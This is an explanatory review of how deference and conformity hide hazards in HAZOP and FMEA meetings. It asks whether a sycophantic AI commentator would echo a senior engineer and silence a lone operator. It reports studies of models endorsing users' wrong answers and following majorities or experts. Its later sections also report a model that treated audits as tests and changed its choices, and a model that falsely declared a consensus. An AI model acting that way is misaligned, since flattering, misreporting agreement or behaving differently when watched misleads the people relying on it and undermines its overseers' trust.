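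The sheet's reading list includes Aspinall's *HAZOPS and human factors* (2006) and a 2020 paper by Olsen and colleagues that combines a systematic literature review with interviews. But the regulator doesn't link any of its statements to a particular source, and it gives no figures. The sheet is therefore good evidence of what concerns a regulator but weak evidence of how often those problems occur. The same goes for Primatech's *Cognitive Biases in PHA*, which adds peer pressure and anchoring (the pull of the first number or opinion people hear) and recommends a devil's advocate. Psychologists have measured conformity in the laboratory, but not in a HAZOP.

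The hardest case Feltoe describes is a dominant person who is also the leader's boss and has asked to attend. Other members may feel intimidated and stop taking part, and a leader who intervenes may face repercussions later. A design engineer can have a similar effect by answering every deviation with reasons why it can't happen. The study may then turn into a conversation between the engineer and the leader, with everyone else watching. An AI commentator that endorsed the engineer's answers would add a third voice to that conversation without making the operator more likely to join it, though nobody has observed this in a real meeting.

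Feltoe's remedies include asking particular people questions by name and giving the dominant person a job such as scribing. Scribing may keep that person busy, but it also lets them fill in the worksheet. If Primatech is right that typing is a form of control over the team, this remedy could worsen the record even if it improves the discussion.

Feltoe also thinks most of these problems are uncommon. In Feltoe's experience, the two common ones are too little time and a poor design review before the HAZOP. This is some evidence against the idea that deference is the main reason teams miss hazards, but it is limited because a leader who can see that time is short still can't see doubts that nobody has voiced.

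People also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to rank. MacGregor lists three reasons why operators may not mention that a drawing is wrong. They may be unsure, they may think the error unimportant because other safeguards exist, or they may have lost track of which valve the team is discussing. The operator in the tank example might assume that the driver always watches the level anyway. A direct question about the alarm during transfers might bring out that assumption, while a friendlier atmosphere would do little.

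Teams can defer to operators as well. TÜV Rheinland's *The Leading Edge*, an article on good HAZOP leaders, asks who, if not the leader, will challenge an operator who assures the team that a practice is routine. The operator giving that assurance might have bypassed an alarm for years without trouble.

New Zealand's qualifications authority, NZQA, expects a competent person to handle "non-ideal situations", which include dominant personalities, quiet personalities, defensive design engineers, fatigue and disagreements between participants. A leader who took that list literally might try to smooth over an operator's objection, even though the meeting is held partly to bring out such objections.

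### How much the facilitator matters

Practitioners nearly all agree that the leader's manner affects the result. *Rethinking HAZOP Leadership*, Morrison's master's dissertation, surveyed 35 leaders, scribes and team members. Interpersonal skills were rated as important as technical competence in a leader by 66 per cent, and more important by 26 per cent. Respondents said that leaders who communicated clearly, listened and stayed neutral drew more people into the discussion. They described disengaged participants and missed opportunities where leaders lacked these skills.

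Morrison fairly calls the findings indicative rather than definitive, since the survey recorded what people in the trade believe and did not check any of the studies they had worked on. People who choose to answer a survey about HAZOP leadership may also think it matters more than most people in the trade do. *PHA Facilitation and Teamwork Dynamics* (2015), a conference talk based on direct experience, gives a similar view. It attributes differences between studies to the facilitator's skill and the team's attitudes, and describes a bad PHA as "one of the worst punishments for a gung ho engineer or operator".

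*Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025), an Indonesian study, comes closer to measuring an effect. It compared the safeguards recorded in 16 HAZOPs from similar oil and gas facilities with those on each facility's drawings. The safeguards were basic control systems, alarms with manual responses, automatic safety functions, and mechanical protection such as relief valves. Completeness varied significantly with the facilitator's experience and with how consistently the team applied the method. It also tended to improve when teams revalidated their studies.

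This is evidence that facilitation affects the record, but with only 16 studies and no random assignment, experienced facilitators may have had better documents or better teams. The measure also detects little of what people leave unsaid, because a team scores well by listing every safeguard on the drawing. The high-level alarm is on the drawing, so the draft row for the solvent tank would get full credit for including it even if nobody mentioned that people switch it off.

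It is less clear how tightly a facilitator should control the discussion. MacGregor found that teams tended to move on before they had identified every credible cause. For example, once they had dealt with blocked flow and high pressure in a vessel, they overlooked overheating. *EHAZOP* (2024) reports a small workshop that adapted HAZOP to look for ethical hazards in an assistive robot called Ari. The researchers thought the best results came when participants directed the discussion themselves. The group identified 21 examples of ethical hazards but ran out of time before fully exploring the guide words and the robot's functions. The workshop had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the freedom was worth the lost coverage. A leader can miss the bypass by cutting the operator off to save time, or by never reaching the node about the solvent tank.

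### Scenarios that a rule removes

A team can overrule a member who speaks up clearly because it has a rule that excludes the kind of hazard she raises. In a case described in a book on process safety culture (CCPS, 2018), a newly hired process safety coordinator attended an update of her plant's PHA. The leader was a long-serving process engineer who had led many of the plant's earlier studies. The team discarded many scenarios that the coordinator believed should be included, on the grounds that they required several failures. Engineers call this objection "double jeopardy".

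When she raised it with the leader afterwards, he told her that the plant had done its PHAs this way for years, and that none of its many auditors and government inspectors had objected. She said her previous plant did consider multiple failures. She thought this was a fundamental flaw, but he seemed to think it a minor technical detail. She also found that the team had recorded consequences milder than the credible worst case, because it assumed that some safeguards would work. The leader replied that those safeguards had never failed and staff tested them regularly. He felt insulted that someone who knew nothing about the plant's approach would challenge his earlier studies.

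CCPS judges that the coordinator was almost certainly right about the discarded scenarios. Many accidents involve several failures, and the one at Bhopal involved up to seven, some of which were not independent of each other. The case is a single, anonymous teaching example, and it doesn't include how many scenarios were discarded or whether any of them later happened. But it shows that speaking up isn't always enough. The coordinator raised the problem, and the person who controlled the study heard her and did not take it up.

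The double-jeopardy rule is partly sensible, because two unrelated failures rarely coincide. Suppose, using invented numbers, that once a year a tanker brings more solvent than the tank can hold and the driver keeps pumping, and that the alarm fails one time in a hundred. The tank would then overflow about once a century, and a busy team might reasonably put the scenario aside. But if people bypass the alarm during half of all transfers, the tank will overflow about once every two years. The scenario still needs two things to go wrong, but one of them has become routine. Only the operator knows about the bypassing, and the team will not find out if it drops the subject as soon as somebody says "two failures".

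Crediting safeguards too early can hide the same hazard. If the team assumes the alarm works, it will write "driver stops pumping" as the consequence of overfilling and leave the fire out of the row. Feltoe therefore wants the design engineer to begin by assuming the safeguards have failed, and to assess them only after the team has identified the hazard.

FMEA teams can miss combinations of failures even without such a rule. The UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* lists as a disadvantage of the method that teams generally analyse equipment failures one by one, so they may overlook important combinations. The ministry adds that most accidents have a significant human or external contribution, which FMEA does not usually treat as a failure mode.

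### From the discussion to the worksheet

What a team discusses may not reach the record. Turner (2019), in *Risk Assessing the Risk Identification Process*, applied a form of failure analysis to hazard meetings and listed more than forty ways they can go wrong. A team may identify a deviation that nobody writes down. The scribe may mishear or fall behind. After the meeting, somebody checking the record may change it without the team's agreement. Turner also describes how, in practically every study, teams record only the hazards they consider credible. If the engineer persuades the team that nobody would bypass the alarm, the record will not show that the operator raised the possibility.

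Turner worked from a general model of these meetings and did not estimate how likely or serious each failure is. Turner's list of failures includes teams that can't think of a hazard, members who misunderstand each other and a facilitator who loses the team's attention, but it omits a member who sees a hazard and decides not to mention it.

Feltoe recommends that the final report describe every hazard without an action as manageable with existing controls. This is a reasonable way to make a team stand behind its work, but it would turn "Action: None" in the tank example into a written assurance that the alarm is enough, with the operator listed among those who attended. Feltoe also holds every member responsible for the accuracy of the record, and wants the minutes shown on a screen as the scribe types them. The operator would then see the wording in time to object, but would be objecting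 to something the rest of the team had apparently accepted.

### How an FMEA team settles a score

In an FMEA, a team member may express a doubt as a score, and the usual way of reaching agreement can erase it. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists first scored each failure mode separately. Where their scores differed, the team talked until it agreed on one, and it did not formally record the differences. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* describes a similar procedure in an influential radiotherapy report, for which nine people each gave estimates, discussed them as a group and then pooled them.

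Suppose that five people score how often the tank's alarm gives no warning, and the operator's 7 stands against four 3s. With severity at 9 and detection at 4, as before, each way of settling the matter gives a different result:

| What the team records for occurrence | Resulting RPN |
|---|---|
| The majority's score, 3 | 108 |
| The average, 3.8 | 137 |
| The operator's score, 7 | 252 |
| The range, 3 to 7 | 108 to 252 |

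A later reader can tell only from the range that somebody disagreed. The average moves slightly towards the operator's rating, but a reader would take 3.8 for mild general concern and have no reason to ask about a bypass.

Teams do not have to force agreement. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, a working group agreed on what each of its 63 failure modes meant but not on all the scores. Even after discussion, members found detection harder to agree on than severity or occurrence, and the group published how widely the scores varied. The group had an advantage over a plant team because its members came from different institutions and presumably did not report to one another.

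Agreement also doesn't make a score correct. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* points out that nobody knows how well individual or consensus scores match the true values, and proposes estimating occurrence and detection from a clinic's own quality-control data. The equivalent for the solvent tank would be a log of when people bypassed the alarm. If the plant kept one, the operator could point to it instead of having to win an argument with the engineer.

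Outsiders can sometimes see what a team left out. In the English antibiotics project, Shebl and colleagues asked 56 health professionals to comment on the finished FMEA. Only three replied, all senior doctors. One named important failures that the teams had not identified, such as not checking for allergies or not recording the patient's weight and age, and thought some failures deserved a much higher priority. This is one person's opinion, but that doctor had no part in reaching the consensus.

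### Listening to the meeting itself

Aviation researchers have gone further, because cockpits have voice recorders. *A context for error*, from Australia's transport accident investigator (ATSB), applies conversation analysis to such recordings, using very detailed transcripts to study how each remark follows from the one before. The researchers looked at moments when both pilots talked at once, the captain's corrections of the copilot, and the copilot's silences after the captain had spoken. They concluded that the way the two pilots interacted had helped create conditions for making an error and failing to detect it.

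No published study appears to have done this with a HAZOP or FMEA meeting. Turner's time stamps show how long a team spent on each row but not who talked. The observers at the London blood-thinner clinic saw one topic drop out of the record, which suggests that observing meetings is worthwhile, but the team had discussed that topic openly.

A recording of the solvent-tank meeting might show the operator starting a sentence and giving it up when the engineer spoke first or a comment appeared on the screen, but it would miss any doubt the operator never began to express. To count such unspoken doubts, a researcher would have to ask each member privately before the meeting what they knew about the plant, then check whether the worksheet included it.

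## Why agreement silences a lone objector

After the engineer has called the alarm adequate and nobody has objected, the operator has to decide whether to contradict what looks like a settled view. Social psychologists have studied people in that position since the 1950s, mostly with students and simple laboratory tasks. Their experiments support the worry that agreement can silence someone who knows better, but also suggest that this is much less likely when one other person dissents. It is less clear whether agreement or dissent from a language model has the same effect as it does from a person.

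### Asch's experiment with lines

In the best-known of these experiments, seven to nine male students sat in a room and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. All but one were working for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The real participant heard most of their answers before giving his own. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, reported that the 123 participants went along with the wrong answer 36.8 per cent of the time. People who judged the lines without this pressure made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time.

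About a quarter of the participants never gave in. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) objects that psychologists usually present the experiment as a story about conformity, although roughly two-thirds of the answers under pressure were independent. The correction is fair, but a hazard study would still have a serious problem if conformity made it miss a third of the hazards that only one team member had noticed.

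Asch also interviewed the participants. Some had quickly decided that they were wrong and the majority was right. Others suspected that the majority was just following the first person to answer, but went along anyway. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had done so, which suggests that asking a hazard team afterwards whether anyone held back might not reveal much.

The size of the majority mattered only up to a point:

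| People giving the wrong answer | Participant's errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 31.8% |
| 4 | 35.1% |
| 7 | 37.1% |
| 15 | 31.2% |

Unanimity mattered much more. When one other person in the room gave correct answers, participants made a quarter as many errors. A dissenter who was wrong also helped. In one variation, the majority chose a moderately wrong line and a single dissenter chose a worse one, and participants' errors fell to 9 per cent. Macmillan's *Conformity*, a textbook chapter, describes a later experiment in which participants conformed less even when the dissenter wore thick glasses and complained of not seeing the lines well.

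With a truthful partner for the first six trials, 18 of 27 participants stayed completely independent. The partner then joined the majority, and participants' errors rose to about the level of people who had never had a partner. Errors rose less when the partner instead left the room, supposedly to see the dean.

Later experiments have mostly found the same effect, though often a smaller one. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, cite a review by Bond and Smith that found an average error rate of 25 per cent across 44 close replications. In their own replication, with 202 students in Bern, the error rate was 33 per cent, but it fell to 25 per cent when they paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer. However, Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, note that one attempted replication using a more ambiguous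 task than judging lines had mixed results.

The higher stakes of hazard analysis may not protect teams from conformity. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues in which participants tried to identify people they had seen. A cash reward for accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. The experiment had only 90 participants, and other research on rewards is contradictory. Still, judging whether an alarm is adequate is usually harder than judging which line is longer, and a nervous operator might rely on the engineer more because the answer matters.

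The experiments differ from a HAZOP in other ways. Asch's participants could see the same lines as everyone else and had no way to explain the disagreement. The operator has seen people bypass the alarm and can tell the others so, which should make it easier to object. But the students in Bern were strangers who would never have to work together, while the operator may need the engineer's goodwill next week. Franzen and Mader list the effect of familiarity as an open question.

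### Two reasons to go along

Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* distinguishes two reasons why people conform. Normative influence leads people to do what others expect of them, for instance to avoid ridicule. Informational influence leads people to treat what others say as evidence about the world. An operator's objection goes unrecorded on the worksheet whether the operator keeps quiet for fear of looking foolish (normative influence) or because they think "she must know about some interlock that I don't" (informational influence).

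To tell the two apart, Deutsch and Gerard tested 101 students in a repeat of Asch's experiment and varied how visible each person was. Some sat face to face with three people who gave wrong answers. Others sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button, while lights supposedly showed what three other students had chosen. Each person judged 36 sets of lines.

| Situation | Average errors in the majority's direction |
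|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.1 |
| Anonymous | 5.9 |
| Anonymous, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.5 |
| Anonymous, after writing down an answer on an erasable pad | 3.9 |
| Anonymous, after writing down and signing an answer | 1.4 |

Anonymity removed only a small part of the effect, which suggests that many participants took the others' answers as evidence. Some had not realised that they were anonymous, so the true reduction may be larger. The prize, a pair of theatre tickets for each member of the winning groups, more than doubled the errors, even though it should have encouraged accuracy. Seven of the 15 people in that condition mentioned feeling an obligation to the rest of the group. Members of a hazard team also share a task and a result, so they may feel a similar obligation.

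Uncertainty also made people easier to influence. Participants made more errors when they judged the lines from memory. Those who started with the memory trials made more errors over the whole session than those who started with the lines in view (5.7 against 4.1). Deutsch and Gerard thought that people who had given in once found it easier to give in again. If that also happens in a HAZOP, an operator who lets a doubtful point pass on the first morning may raise fewer objections for the rest of the week.

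Deutsch and Gerard also considered influence from a machine. Someone who misjudges the length of a line might well change their mind if a trusted measuring instrument showed a different length, but Deutsch and Gerard saw almost nothing normative in that influence. By that reasoning, a model's comment would sway the operator mainly as evidence. The operator might assume that the model had read the plant's documents and found nothing wrong with the alarm.

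A sycophantic comment is poor evidence because it depends on what the engineer has just said. Suppose the operator starts out thinking the alarm is as likely to be adequate as not, and believes the engineer gets such questions right 80 per cent of the time. Hearing the engineer call the alarm adequate should raise the operator's confidence that it is to 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. Agreement from a second, independent judge with the same record would multiply the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. If the model only echoes the engineer, the operator's confidence should stay at 80 per cent, but an operator who doesn't know the model is echoing will count the same opinion twice.

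A model could also create normative pressure indirectly. If its comment persuades the maintenance technician and the safety engineer to nod, the operator has to disagree with two colleagues as well as the model.

### Do people conform to machines?

Experiments on whether people conform to robots have had mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports that Brandstetter and colleagues repeated Asch's experiment with robots in place of the human majority and found no significant conformity. Salomons and colleagues used a different version of the task and found that people did conform to a group of robots. In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), adults gave in to human peers but resisted robots, while children gave in to the robots.

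People may resist because they don't regard a robot as a member of their group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites a 1990 version of Asch's experiment in which public conformity was 58 per cent when the majority belonged to the participant's own group and only 8 per cent when it belonged to another. A model that the team sees as software might therefore exert little social pressure, though it could still seem well informed.

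Language models argue in fluent prose, which the robots in these experiments did not do, and newer studies suggest that their agreement can sway adults. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people predict from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000, would reoffend, or would want to see a date again. Participants gave an answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then answered again. The AIs were simple statistical models, each right 70 per cent of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o. The most telling cases are those in which the participant was right at first and the AI, or most of the AIs, disagreed:

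| Prediction | Kept the right answer against one AI | Against three AIs that all disagreed | Against two AIs, with a third agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 49% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 73% | 42% | 75% |
| Second date | 56% | 32% | 65% |

The last two columns resemble Asch's result. People were much more likely to stick with a correct answer when one AI disagreed with the others. But the researchers did not assign the splits at random, so the profiles on which the AIs split may have differed from the rest in other ways. Following the AIs was also often sensible, because participants' own first answers were right only 64 per cent of the time.

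Participants reported little pressure from the AIs, with average ratings never above 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Giving the AIs faces and names did not significantly change how much people relied on them. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that people took agreement among the AIs as a sign of correctness, which fits Deutsch and Gerard's reasoning.

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, found almost the reverse. Their 94 participants discussed two social issues with one, three or five AI agents. People felt more pressure to agree when there were more agents, but did not find the agents' views more informative. When the agents disagreed with them, participants with three agents moved about half a point towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those with one agent moved slightly away from it. Five agents did not produce a significantly larger shift than one,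 perhaps because people resented being outnumbered.

The difference may come from the kind of question asked. Opinion questions on social issues have no correct answer, so people learn little from agreement among machines. Whether someone earned more than $50,000 has a correct answer, as does whether the alarm will stay in service during a transfer, so the operator's case is closer to Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment. Song and colleagues' results are more reassuring about a single model, since only one of the 31 people who talked with one agent reported feeling any pressure to agree.

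In both of these studies, each participant faced the machines alone. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) instead mixed people and AI agents in the same groups. People were less willing to adopt an expression they thought came from an AI, but more willing to adopt one close to the group's norm. The second tendency grew stronger as the share of agents rose, so it would be relatively weak in a hazard team with one model among six or seven people. But if the model repeats what the engineer has said, people may come to see the view as the group's and stop discounting it because it came from an AI.

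### Facts that only one person holds

Groups can overlook what one member knows even when nobody feels any pressure to agree. Psychologists study this with the hidden-profile task, in which a group must choose between options and can find the best one only by pooling facts that its members hold separately. Here is a small invented version, in which three people choose between two ways of protecting the solvent tank and every point in favour carries the same weight:

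| Points in favour | Alarm | Automatic shut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Known to all three | 3 | 1 |
| Known only to the engineer | 0 | 1 |
| Known only to the operator | 0 | 1 |
| Known only to the technician | 0 | 1 |
| What each person can see | 3 | 2 |
| What the three know together | 3 | 4 |

Each person arrives preferring the alarm, by three points to two. If they compare preferences, they will immediately agree on the wrong choice. To discover that the shut-off is better, all three need to mention the fact that each of them alone knows.

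In 1985 Stasser and Titus gave student groups a problem of this kind, a choice between candidates for student president. The groups mostly talked about what everyone already knew and tended to settle on the candidate their members had favoured at the start. In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled later experiments and found the same bias towards shared facts. Groups with a hidden profile were also much less likely to choose correctly than groups whose members all had the full information.

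Part of this common-knowledge effect is arithmetic. Suppose each of six people has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that only one of them knows then has a 30 per cent chance of coming up, while a fact that all six know has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁶). A model that has read only the shared documents acts as a seventh person who knows only the shared facts. It raises the chance for those facts to 92 per cent and leaves the operator's fact at 30 per cent.

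Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had 138 groups of three choose the best of three job candidates in an online chat. For each candidate, each member saw four facts that everyone had and two that nobody else had. The 46 groups that worked without help mentioned on average only 1.7 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, and 15 of them (33 per cent) chose correctly.

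Other groups had a language model that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when agreement came too quickly. It did not know the right answer. 26 of 46 groups (57 per cent) chose correctly, whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. Members mentioned 2.3 of the private facts instead of 1.7 when it wrote to the whole group. They mentioned 1.9 when it wrote privately, an increase that could be due to chance, so better sharing may not explain the whole gain. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and the model also made unanimous votes more common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading a last member to join two who were already right.

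This is encouraging for AI in meetings generally, and it shows that more agreement at the end of a discussion is not necessarily a bad sign. The model in this experiment questioned early agreement, which is the opposite of what a sycophantic commentator does.

Early disagreement seems to help even when everyone is mistaken. In 2006 Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups whose members began with different preferences made better decisions than groups whose members began with the same one, even when no member had started with the right answer. People who disagree have to give reasons, and those reasons often include facts that the others did not have. An operator who wrongly suspected the tank's vent might therefore still help the team if the argument led someone to mention the bypass.

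The bypassed alarm resembles a privately held fact in a hidden profile. One person knows about it, everyone else has reason to be satisfied without it, and the conversation drifts towards what is on the drawing. But a hazard known to only one person is probably harder to bring out in some respects. People in these experiments know they are choosing between a few named options, and they usually have a sheet of facts in front of them. A hazard search has no fixed set of options. The operator has to recognise that an everyday habit is relevant, and the others have no blank space on a form where they could see that something is missing. The facts in the experiments are also harmless to reveal, while mentioning the bypass might get a colleague into trouble.

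In other respects it should be easier. In a hidden profile, several people usually have to contribute before the answer changes, but the operator can change the row with one sentence. The team also does not have to reject one option to accept another, because it can add the bypass to the worksheet without deciding that the engineer was wrong about anything else.

### What to expect from a model in the meeting

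These experiments lead to two predictions about hazard teams, neither of which anyone appears to have tested. The first is that a model that joins the majority makes a lone objector less likely to speak, because it makes the group look more unanimous. Asch's figures suggest that this would matter most early in a discussion. A second opponent raised errors from 3.6 to 13.6 per cent and a third raised them to 31.8, but opponents beyond the fourth made little difference. In the tank example only the engineer has spoken, so the model is the second voice. If four colleagues had already agreed aloud, the same comment would probably add very little. Asch's percentages can't be applied to a HAZOP, and a model may influence people less than a person would.

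The second prediction is that a model that backs the objector could serve as the ally. This could help no matter how many people have already agreed, because an ally works by breaking the unanimity. If the results with mistaken and short-sighted allies carry over to machines, the model need not be right or well regarded by the team. Support from an AI may also have drawbacks. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which junior members participated more when an AI passed on their objections anonymously, but felt less safe.

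The second prediction is less likely to hold because a model can support an objection only after somebody has voiced it, unless it raises the doubt itself. While the operator is silent, the engineer's view is the only one available to agree with. Even if the operator speaks and the model agrees, it may switch sides once the engineer replies. Asch's participants lost nearly all the benefit of an ally who later joined the majority, so an operator whose supporter gave way at the first counterargument might be no better off than one who never had support.

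## Whom a sycophantic model agrees with when people disagree

Du and colleagues point out that people flatter within a hierarchy that everyone understands, while a chatbot has no fixed place in one and adapts to whoever controls the prompts. In a hazard meeting, the model may receive comments from several people who disagree. It could side with the majority, the most senior person, the last speaker or whoever typed the prompt. Researchers have tested each possibility to some extent, but mostly one at a time, with invented speakers and multiple-choice questions.

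### Why training on approval produces agreement

Developers train language models partly on human approval. People compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict those choices as a score, and developers adjust the language model so that its replies score highly. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* that people tend to favour agreement, so the score rewards it too. They cite a theoretical result that this training amplifies agreement whenever agreeing scores higher than correcting.

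An example with invented numbers shows how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. Suppose raters prefer the agreeable reply to the corrective one 55 times in 100. In the usual statistical model of such choices, the gap between the two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training usually includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Such training multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e raised to the score gap divided by the strength of the penalty. With a penalty strength of 0.1, this factor is e², or about 7.4, so a model that used to agree half the time would agree 88 per cent of the time.

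### How often current models give way

Published rates of sycophancy vary widely because researchers measure different things. According to *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), some studies change the user's stated opinion and check whether the model's answer changes with it. Others let the model answer first and then push back. A third group looks for praise and validation, which a model can give without changing its judgement.

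Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues used the second approach on eight recent models, with extended reasoning switched off. Each conversation began with a neutral question. The user then pushed a particular answer three times, and two other models judged whether the final reply endorsed it. The results leave out conversations in which the model agreed from the start:

| What the user pushed | Model endorsed it at the end |
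|---|---|
| A wrong fact that one lookup could correct | 1.3% |
| A wrong puzzle answer that one clue could refute | 6.4% |
| A wrong puzzle answer that took 4 to 16 clues to refute | 29.7% |
| An exact value for something nobody can know | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

The type of task explained much more of the variation than the choice of model, and the wording of the pressure explained almost none. Repeating the answer worked slightly better than emotional appeals or bad arguments. Most of the final endorsements (84 per cent) first appeared right after the first push.

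On the harder puzzles, models adopted the user's wrong answer in 3.5 per cent of conversations when they could reliably solve the puzzle themselves, compared with 35.5 per cent when they could not. When the researchers let two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, reason as much as possible, neither adopted a wrong answer on any puzzle or equation.

A model can check on a drawing whether the solvent tank has a high-level alarm, but it can't check whether the alarm will be in service during a delivery if nobody has written down that people bypass it. Assessing the engineer's opinion on that point is therefore more like a puzzle the model can't solve. Extra reasoning probably wouldn't help much, because the plant's documents, unlike the puzzles, don't contain all the information needed to find the answer.

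Other studies have used more natural topics. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found sycophantic answers to medical questions in 7 per cent of longer conversations. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.4 to 14 per cent. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) analysed 10,019 conversations in which people discussed decisions with a chatbot. The baseline chatbot was more likely to agree than disagree with the person in all 30 of the study's decision tasks.

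In June 2026 Anthropic reported from its own tests that sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 had "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. But with reasoning off, Sonnet 5 deferred to the user in 13 of 24 conversations about deep puzzles it couldn't solve. A model may improve overall and still defer when it has no way to check a claim.

Scores from such tests may also not carry over to real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards. In 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, there was internal evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation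 awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how this changed the model's behaviour. No published result appears to show whom Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra sides with when several people in a conversation disagree.

### Several people, one user

Chat software usually gives a model three kinds of text: the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own replies. In a six-person meeting, the software has to put everyone's remarks into the user's messages, perhaps with a name before each one. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that training also assumes a single user and reduces people's preferences to a single score. They suggest that a model without a rule for settling conflicts may favour assertive wording, roles that come up often or whichever account seems dominant. They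 did not test this, but an engineer who does most of the talking would have all three advantages over a quiet operator.

Their benchmark tested 26 models on conflicting instructions from different users, such as a chief executive ordering a halt to work that an engineer wants to continue. Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy, for instance, fell from 94.2 to 86.8 per cent.

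In these tests, the correct response was to put company goals and higher-ranking users first. That makes sense when deciding whose instructions to follow, but an engineer's rank is no evidence that an alarm will be switched on. A model that did well on the benchmark might therefore be worse at taking account of what the operator says. Yang, Zhu and colleagues themselves warn that building in seniority alone could reinforce existing differences in power. *Harness-MU* (2026) describes an AI agent that does build in seniority, weighting users by authority and treating the core goals of the highest-ranking users as fixed.

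The benchmark also included scheduling a meeting for several people. GLM-5.3, the best model at this task, still failed in a fifth of its conversations. Llama 3 70B, an older model, once declared a consensus although a participant had said the time didn't work. An AI scribe that made the same mistake could record the alarm as adequate after the operator had objected.

*SDARE-Bench* (2026) comes closer to a group discussion. It tests how models respond to conversations in which people express stigma. Models reproduced the stigma significantly more often when the researchers replaced the stigmatized person and their defender with extra speakers who reinforced the stigma. The models seemed to align with the user's view or with the group's apparent practical goal, which in a HAZOP late in the day might well be to finish the worksheet row. But replacing the two speakers also removed their arguments,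 so the models may have been responding to the loss of information rather than following the majority.

### The majority

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that current models follow a majority. The study tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on sentences with a missing word. Each model first filled the blank freely 100 times, which showed the words it tended to use. It then chose between words 100 times alone, and 100 times after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

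When the other participants used a word the model already used fairly often, one participant raised that word's share of the answers by 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. With ten participants, the increase was 30 points for new words close in meaning to the model's favourite, 24 for words that shared some of its meaning, and zero for words with a very different meaning. The effect changed little between five and ten participants. Across models, the increase for familiar words ranged from 33 points for Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

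Several words could often fit the blank, so following the majority wasn't necessarily a mistake. But hazard teams also choose between similar phrases. A model might resist a claim that the tank needs no alarm. It might still change "adequate if it stays in service" to "adequate" because several people have used the shorter phrase, which would remove the condition that matters most to the operator.

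A single dissenter made Asch's participants less likely to conform, but does not reliably do the same for a model. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Llama 3 70B conformed 69.9 per cent of the time to a majority of six agents and 32.6 per cent of the time to a majority of three. But Qwen2 72B conformed more when one of the six agents dissented, 39.9 per cent of the time instead of 30. Both models are now old. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that yield to the majority still represent their original premise internally, so a model's public agreement may not reflect everything it has worked out.

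Adding more AI agents can make the problem worse. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reviews experiments in which agents debating one another changed correct answers to incorrect ones under peer pressure. In one study it cites, sycophancy between agents caused them to agree too early and made them less accurate than a single agent. A company that uses one model to draft the worksheet and another to check it cannot assume that the two reached their conclusions independently.

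### The senior person or expert

Most experiments find that models give extra weight to people described as experts. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models that nine others had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. On reading comprehension, the models followed a wrong answer 37 per cent of the time when it came from experts and 16 per cent when it came from other language models. On moral questions, the figures were 64 and 39 per cent. Friends had about as much influence as other language models.

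They also set one human against one language model, which is closer to a disagreement in a meeting. The models seldom changed their original answers, but when the human was an expert, 81 to 95 per cent of the changes were towards the human. When the human was a friend, most changes were towards the language model.

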